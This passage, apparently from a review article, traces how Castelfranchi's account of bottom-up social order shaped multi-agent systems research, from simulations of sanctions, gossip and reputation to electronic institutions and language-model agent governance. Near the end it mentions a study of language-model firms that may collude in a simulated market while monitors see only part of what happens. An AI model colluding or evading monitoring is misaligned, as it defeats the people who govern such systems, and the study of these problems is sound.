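Saam and Harrer also tried sanctions. Norm-followers now started with twice the outsiders' strength and could punish attacks by outsiders nearby. A punishment took six units from the offender and four from the punisher, but it also raised the punisher's "power", which made its food more nutritious. With these advantages, norm-followers narrowly beat blind agents, by 3,717 to 3,437, and lost heavily to strategic ones, by 2,086 to 6,195. Saam and Harrer warned that their treatment of power was incomplete, since agents accumulated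 it without using it up. The result is a poor guide to sanctions in general, but it shows that punishing cheats does not always make norm-following advantageous.

### Can norm-following spread?

A simulation whose agents are built to follow a norm can show which agents the norm puts at a disadvantage and how information changes this. But bottom-up social control depends on agents adopting the norm and keeping it, which such a simulation cannot show.

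Paolucci and Conte (1999), in *Reproduction of Normative Agents*, compared how well the different strategies reproduced, including when agents exchanged information about reputation. They concluded that "there may be an adaptive advantage in acting pro-socially". If reproductive success decides which strategies survive, norm-followers could persist without a programmer fixing their numbers.

Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001) got a bleaker result in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*. Their agents gathered sugar on a larger grid and could mark cells as their own. Agents could pick up the habit of respecting others' marks from neighbours or inherit it from parents, and could also lose it. If everyone respected the marks, populations survived hardships that otherwise wiped them out, because sugar had time to grow back. But when only half the agents began with the habit,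 it died out in all but two of the runs. Agents that ignored the marks ate better in the short term and had more children. Once the habit had gone, the population usually died out too.

Punishment preserved the norm when punishers lost nothing by punishing, and it worked best when agents could see far enough for many of them to witness an offence. When punishing involved a loss, the willingness to punish declined from the start. Agents that respected property but left the punishing to others benefited from the norm without that loss. As punishers became rarer, respect for property often collapsed too.

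Flentge and colleagues did not test gossip, because their agents could not recognise or warn one another. Gossip usually takes less effort than a fight, which is the best reason to expect it to avoid the problem. In the 1998 model, however, it took no effort and was always true. Santos and colleagues, in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, examined what happens when reporting on others lowers an agent's own payoff. Only two norms could then sustain cooperation, and only if agents could anticipate whether their opponents would report them. A designer can make reporting easy, but a trader may still prefer to keep a useful warning from its competitors.

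Gossip can do more when agents are free to choose their company, which they were not on the food grid. Giardini and colleagues describe later simulations in which agents contributed to a common pool, and each could gain by leaving the contributions to others. Cooperation was higher when gossiping agents could compare groups and move to a better one than when they could only refuse to contribute. Combining gossip with punishment raised cooperation to its maximum, even in large groups. So although an open system lets cheats escape their reputations, it may also help norm-followers by letting them move away from cheats.

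### Punishment that carries a message

Castelfranchi saw sanctions mainly as messages about norms. Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction*, tested a version of this idea with 100 simulated agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, an agent could penalise a partner that had defected. In one condition, the penalty only lowered the offender's payoff. In the other, the punishing agent could also tell the offender that it had broken a norm. Some agents held a norm of cooperation from the start, and the rest could learn it from what they heard and saw.

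Defecting against a cooperator earned five points and mutual cooperation earned three. A penalty of three points therefore made defection slightly worse than cooperation, and five made it much worse. The smaller penalty established cooperation only when it carried a message and at least 70 of the agents already held the norm. The larger penalty worked with or without a message, but the message reduced the number of penalties from 37,757 to 31,221 and their total cost by 17%, from 62,300 to 51,515. (Andrighetto and Villatoro give 20.93%, which is the difference as a share of the lower total.) When they switched off all penalties after step 600, cooperation lasted longer among agents that had received messages.

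Castelfranchi's theory predicts this pattern, but the programming accounts for much of it. Each agent kept a score of how important the norm seemed, and a higher score made it more likely to cooperate. A penalty with a message counted 0.99 towards the score, three times as much as a penalty alone. Since the agents were programmed to respond to messages, the simulation's contribution is an estimate of how much messages might reduce the need for punishment. Andrighetto and Villatoro took the weights from psychological research on littering, and they cite experiments in which purely symbolic disapproval increased cooperation among people. Those experiments are stronger evidence that the message matters, at least for humans.

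## How did other researchers receive and use the idea?

Researchers who built on Castelfranchi's account of social order usually used only one part of it. Some borrowed his definition but kept a central authority to enforce the norms, while others tried to build the mechanisms that bottom-up control would need. Engineers who faced the same problem in open systems often preferred explicit, designed rules.

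### Borrowing the definition, borrowing the control

Boella and van der Torre, in *Contracts in Multiagent Systems* (2004), quoted Castelfranchi's definition of social order as a pattern that serves some agent's interests. They then modelled an organisation as if it were an agent with beliefs, desires and goals. In their model, an obligation is something the organisation wants a real agent to do, an approach they sum up as "Your wish is my command".

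In their example, a buyer has signed a contract to pay for goods once they have shipped. The contract gives the organisation three new goals:

$$\text{shipped} \to \text{pay} \qquad \text{shipped} \wedge \neg\text{pay} \to V \qquad V \to s$$

It wants the buyer to pay for shipped goods, it wants to count a failure to pay as a violation *V*, and it wants to answer a violation with a sanction *s*. The buyer predicts how the organisation will respond to each choice. If it pays, it loses money it would rather keep, and if it doesn't, it suffers the sanction. A buyer that minds the sanction more should therefore pay. (The paper prints the opposite choice at this point, which must be a slip, since its agents try to leave as few important wishes unfulfilled as possible.)

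In this model, a single authority enforces the norms, and other traders have no part in noticing or punishing violations. Castelfranchi called social order dynamic because agents keep repairing it, whereas Boella and van der Torre's order is dynamic because the organisation adds new norms and repeals old ones. They did keep one bottom-up element, since two agents can create obligations between themselves by signing a contract. But those obligations exist only because the organisation recognises the signatures, whereas Bob's duty to leave Alice the car needed neither a signature nor an organisation.

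Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues (2007), in *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order*, came closer to control from below, and said that they were following Castelfranchi's 2003 article. They worked with a file-sharing network, in which an agent looks for a file by sending a query to its neighbours, who pass it on to theirs. Passing on queries uses computing time and mainly benefits others, so a selfish agent will drop them. The system discourages this as follows:

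1. Each agent has its own "controller", a separate program that observes the messages the agent sends and receives.
2. When a query arrives from a trusted neighbour and still has further to travel, a rule obliges the agent to pass it on.
3. The controller checks whether the agent does so and informs the neighbour's controller, which raises the agent's reputation by 0.01 or lowers it by 0.02.
4. Agents can ask their controllers for their neighbours' reputations. When a neighbour's reputation falls below 0.5, an agent cuts it off, ignoring its queries and sending it none.

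The word "trusted" matters in the rule because, without it, an agent would lose reputation for ignoring a known cheat's queries, and agents that enforced the norm would look like violators.

Grizard and colleagues tested the system with 50 agents, each with two to five neighbours and an initial reputation of 0.8. After five of the 15 cycles, one agent began to drop half the queries it received. Its neighbours started cutting it off around cycle 9, and by cycle 12 no other agent handled its queries. The exclusion was permanent, because an agent without neighbours cannot regain its reputation.

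This was an easy test, with one offender among 49 obedient agents. The size of the sanctions also leaves a loophole. If an agent drops a fraction *p* of queries, each query changes its reputation on average by

$$0.01(1-p) - 0.02p = 0.01 - 0.03p$$

which is negative only if *p* is more than a third. An agent that dropped every fourth query could keep its good name indefinitely. The system also assumes that a trusted third party deploys the controllers, perhaps on the machines of internet providers. The agents therefore decide for themselves whom to shun, but they rely on someone else's honest monitors to know whom to shun.

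Grizard and colleagues also planned to include conventions, which are closer to Castelfranchi's informal norms. For example, agents looking for rare files might want queries to travel far, while those looking for common files would prefer shorter searches that keep the network fast. A controller would report breaches of its agent's preferred conventions and let the agent decide how to respond. The agent could, for instance, move to neighbours with similar preferences. They were still building this part when they published.

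### What agents tell and what they show

Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci, who had worked with Castelfranchi on the food-stealing simulations, developed a theory of reputation in their 2002 book *Reputation in Artificial Societies*. According to Squazzoni's 2004 review, the theory is based on a distinction between image and reputation. An agent's image of another is its own evaluation of that agent, while reputation results from agents passing evaluations on. An agent can know and repeat that a trader has a bad reputation without sharing the opinion. Conte and Paolucci thought game theorists had concentrated on the agent that has a reputation and neglected the agents that spread it.

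They argued that where legal sanctions hardly apply, "social order can but depend upon immaterial, symbolic sanctions". Their simulations gave this some support. Norm-followers reproduced faster than cheaters when offspring inherited their parents' knowledge of reputations, but norm-following was not evolutionarily stable without that inheritance.

The book also dropped the assumption that gossip is always true. Agents could now mistake a cheater for a norm-follower because it happened not to attack, and could miscopy each other's lists. False good reputations helped cheaters considerably, while false bad ones did norm-followers little harm. Conte and Paolucci concluded that agents should spread bad news even when unsure of it, but good news only when certain. This advice is risky for designers because it depends on a false accusation doing little damage. In Hales's simulations, where agents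 judged whole groups, a single misplaced agent was enough to ruin the norm-followers' advantage.

Squazzoni recommended the book but had two main reservations. First, an online society has a designer with a goal, so somebody can say what counts as good conduct, whereas people in a human society constantly renegotiate it. Norm-followers may also form a clan with wicked aims, and he asked whether the person who disrupted the clan at Enron, the American energy company, should count as a "cheater". Second, he regarded the simulations as metaphors without a specific empirical counterpart and wanted experiments with real people.

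In *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS* (2004), Omicini, Ricci and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, repeated his claim that formal norms and central monitoring cannot be the main source of social order in multi-agent systems (MAS). They gave a large role to "behavioural implicit communication", in which an agent performs an ordinary action partly so that others will see and understand it. For example, an agent picks up rubbish on one side of a road, knowing that another agent is watching. The other agent starts on the opposite side, so they divide the work without negotiating. Shunning a cheat or openly keeping a promise can convey a message in the same way.

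Such messages require an environment in which agents can see each other. In the formal model, $\text{Pow}(x, y, \alpha)$ means that the environment allows agent *x* to observe agent *y* performing action *α*, and $\text{Obs}(x, y, \alpha)$ means that *x* is actually doing so. Agents can observe only what the environment allows:

$$\text{Obs} \subseteq \text{Pow}$$

When *y* performs *α*, every agent observing it comes to believe that *y* has done so. Agents can also find out who is observing them. A market designer could use this to make deliveries visible to all buyers while keeping prices private, and let the buyers decide which sellers to watch.

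The model makes Castelfranchi's advice to work on the conditions for order much more concrete, but Omicini and colleagues did not test it. Its rules also allow an agent that knows another is observing it to end the observation, and they then update only that agent's beliefs. A seller could stop a buyer from observing its deliveries, and the buyer would believe it was still watching until it checked. Anyone using the model for social control would have to restrict which agents can end an observation.

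### The case for designed rules

Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (2004), also warned of "unexpected, chaotic behaviours" in open systems without some control. Their solution was the electronic institution, a designed framework that determines which interactions are allowed.

The designer first defines the roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and a common language. Agents meet in "scenes", each with a protocol that specifies who may say what and when. Other rules determine how agents move between scenes and what obligations their statements create. A layer of software checks every message against the specification and rejects any that are not allowed. Designers can simulate the institution with different populations of agents before opening it to outsiders.

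Sierra and colleagues used this approach to let software agents buy fish at several Mediterranean auction houses at once. The price in these auctions falls four steps a second until somebody bids. Gossip would be a poor way to keep order at this speed, since an invalid bid could disrupt the sale long before other traders heard about the bidder.

In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues also favoured rules imposed from outside, which they called policies. An authority can change a policy while the system is running, and the policy applies to agents that have not consented to it or do not know about it. Where possible, the system blocks a forbidden action in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Even very simple agents can therefore comply, and faulty or malicious ones have less opportunity to do harm.

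The main reason Feltovich and colleagues gave was that people will not accept agents whose behaviour they cannot predict. One of their examples is a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to assist astronauts. A policy would require it to signal for some seconds before moving more than a certain distance, so that it didn't hit anyone in the head. They cited Castelfranchi's work on norms and on autonomy, but not his papers on social order.

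In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) added that explicit rules make it easier for agents to plan, and help to allocate risk and liability. They observed that traders can sometimes manage without an outside enforcer, but that this becomes rarer as the stakes rise. They also noted that barriers work only inside the computer system. A bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Conduct outside the system needs norms that somebody enforces, and they listed control by peers as one way to enforce them.

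Castelfranchi could accept much of this, since he never opposed designed rules. Besides repeating his point about justified exceptions, he could reply that an agent unaware of a policy cannot notice when the policy defeats its own purpose or object when others evade it. Feltovich and colleagues partly conceded the point, warning that order can turn into rigidity and that researchers had hardly explored how policies should adapt. Such a reply is strongest where software cannot check the conduct that matters. Auction software, for example, can reject an invalid bid but cannot check whether the fish is fresh. For the flying robot, though, a rule that prevents the collision is plainly better than a complaint afterward.

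How far agents can replace a central enforcer also depends on how much they lose by punishing others. Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, simulated a park with 100 agents, half of whom littered. When punishers lost 0.01 points for each punishment, littering died out if 25% or 50% of the non-litterers were willing to punish. At 10%, the punishers used up their points and began to litter themselves. At 25%, everyone littered if punishers lost one point or more each time. Public information about the state of the park prompted other non-litterers to join in. When each punishment took 0.1 points from the punisher, this information established the norm even at the 10% setting. Savarimuthu and colleagues recommended laws for cases where punishers would lose a lot. Of Castelfranchi's work, they cited only an earlier book he wrote with Conte,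 as background on norms, so their result is relevant to his argument but was not derived from it.

### Turning social concepts into formulas

In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* (2012), Jones, Artikis and Pitt objected to how computer scientists often handle concepts such as trust, role and power. One of their examples is a model of "normative power", the ability to create obligations for others. Its designers specified that any professor can exercise this power to make a student write a paper, but never explained what exercising it involves. Jones, Artikis and Pitt thought the designers had gone straight from an informal description to a formula that a computer could process easily, which left no way to judge whether the resulting system reflected the concept.

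Jones and colleagues proposed a slower method, in which researchers would first develop a theory of the social phenomenon, then analyse its structure in a formal language without worrying about whether a computer can handle it. They would produce a simpler version for computation only after that, and finally a working system. Jones and colleagues accepted that designers have to simplify, but wanted designers to know what they were leaving out.

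Jones and colleagues aimed their criticism at other authors, and it mostly does not apply to Castelfranchi's own work. His account of norms begins with what agents believe and want, and much of it was never turned into a program. The objection applies more to systems that use his ideas. Grizard and colleagues, for instance, began with the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's account of social norms, which requires a mutual belief within a group about what its members ought to do. They implemented this as an exchange of messages about conventions and represented reputation as a number between 0 and 1. They acknowledged that they were simplifying reputation, which meets part of Jones and colleagues' demand.

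Informal norms pose an extra problem because formalising them can change what they are. If agents have to register their conventions with a controller, they replace a tacit understanding like Alice and Bob's with a declaration. Such a system may work well, but its success would not show that agents can create obligations tacitly.

### Networks of language-model agents

Large language models have renewed interest in these questions, since developers now deploy groups of agents that use them, but there is little documented influence from Castelfranchi's argument about social order. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites a paper he wrote with Falcone in 2000 on how trust and reputation affect an agent's decision to follow a norm, but does not use it to argue for bottom-up control.

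Recent governance proposals draw more visibly on the tradition of designed institutions. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models that act as firms in a simulated market and may collude, credits electronic institutions and research on normative multi-agent systems, including Boella's. Collusion is a good case for outside governance because colluding firms can hardly be relied on to police one another. The study also acknowledges that violations are hard to detect in open systems where monitors see only part of what happens.

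A broader framework with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), cites works from the same tradition, as does *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026). *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) also draws on electronic institutions, and builds normative constraints into a system that notifies agents about new knowledge. Castelfranchi's ideas may have reached some of these authors through Boella, though without Castelfranchi's emphasis on control from below.

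*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) most closely resembles Castelfranchi's work. It describes social norms as unwritten, decentralised and largely enforced through approval, reputation and the choice of partners, which is almost the same list as his. It also argues that researchers must make the expectations of language-model agents observable, which fits his insistence on studying the beliefs behind behaviour. But it draws on Robert Axelrod, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson to explain how norms adapt, so the similarity may come from a wider literature on social norms.

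There is some evidence that language-model agents can develop conventions without central direction. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes studies in which whole populations came to favour one convention strongly, although the individual agents had no preference for it. Social control also requires agents to respond when somebody breaks a convention. Language models may still make informal norms easier to work with. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* presents them as a way for agents to reason about norms without anyone first translating those norms into logic, the step that worried Jones and colleagues.
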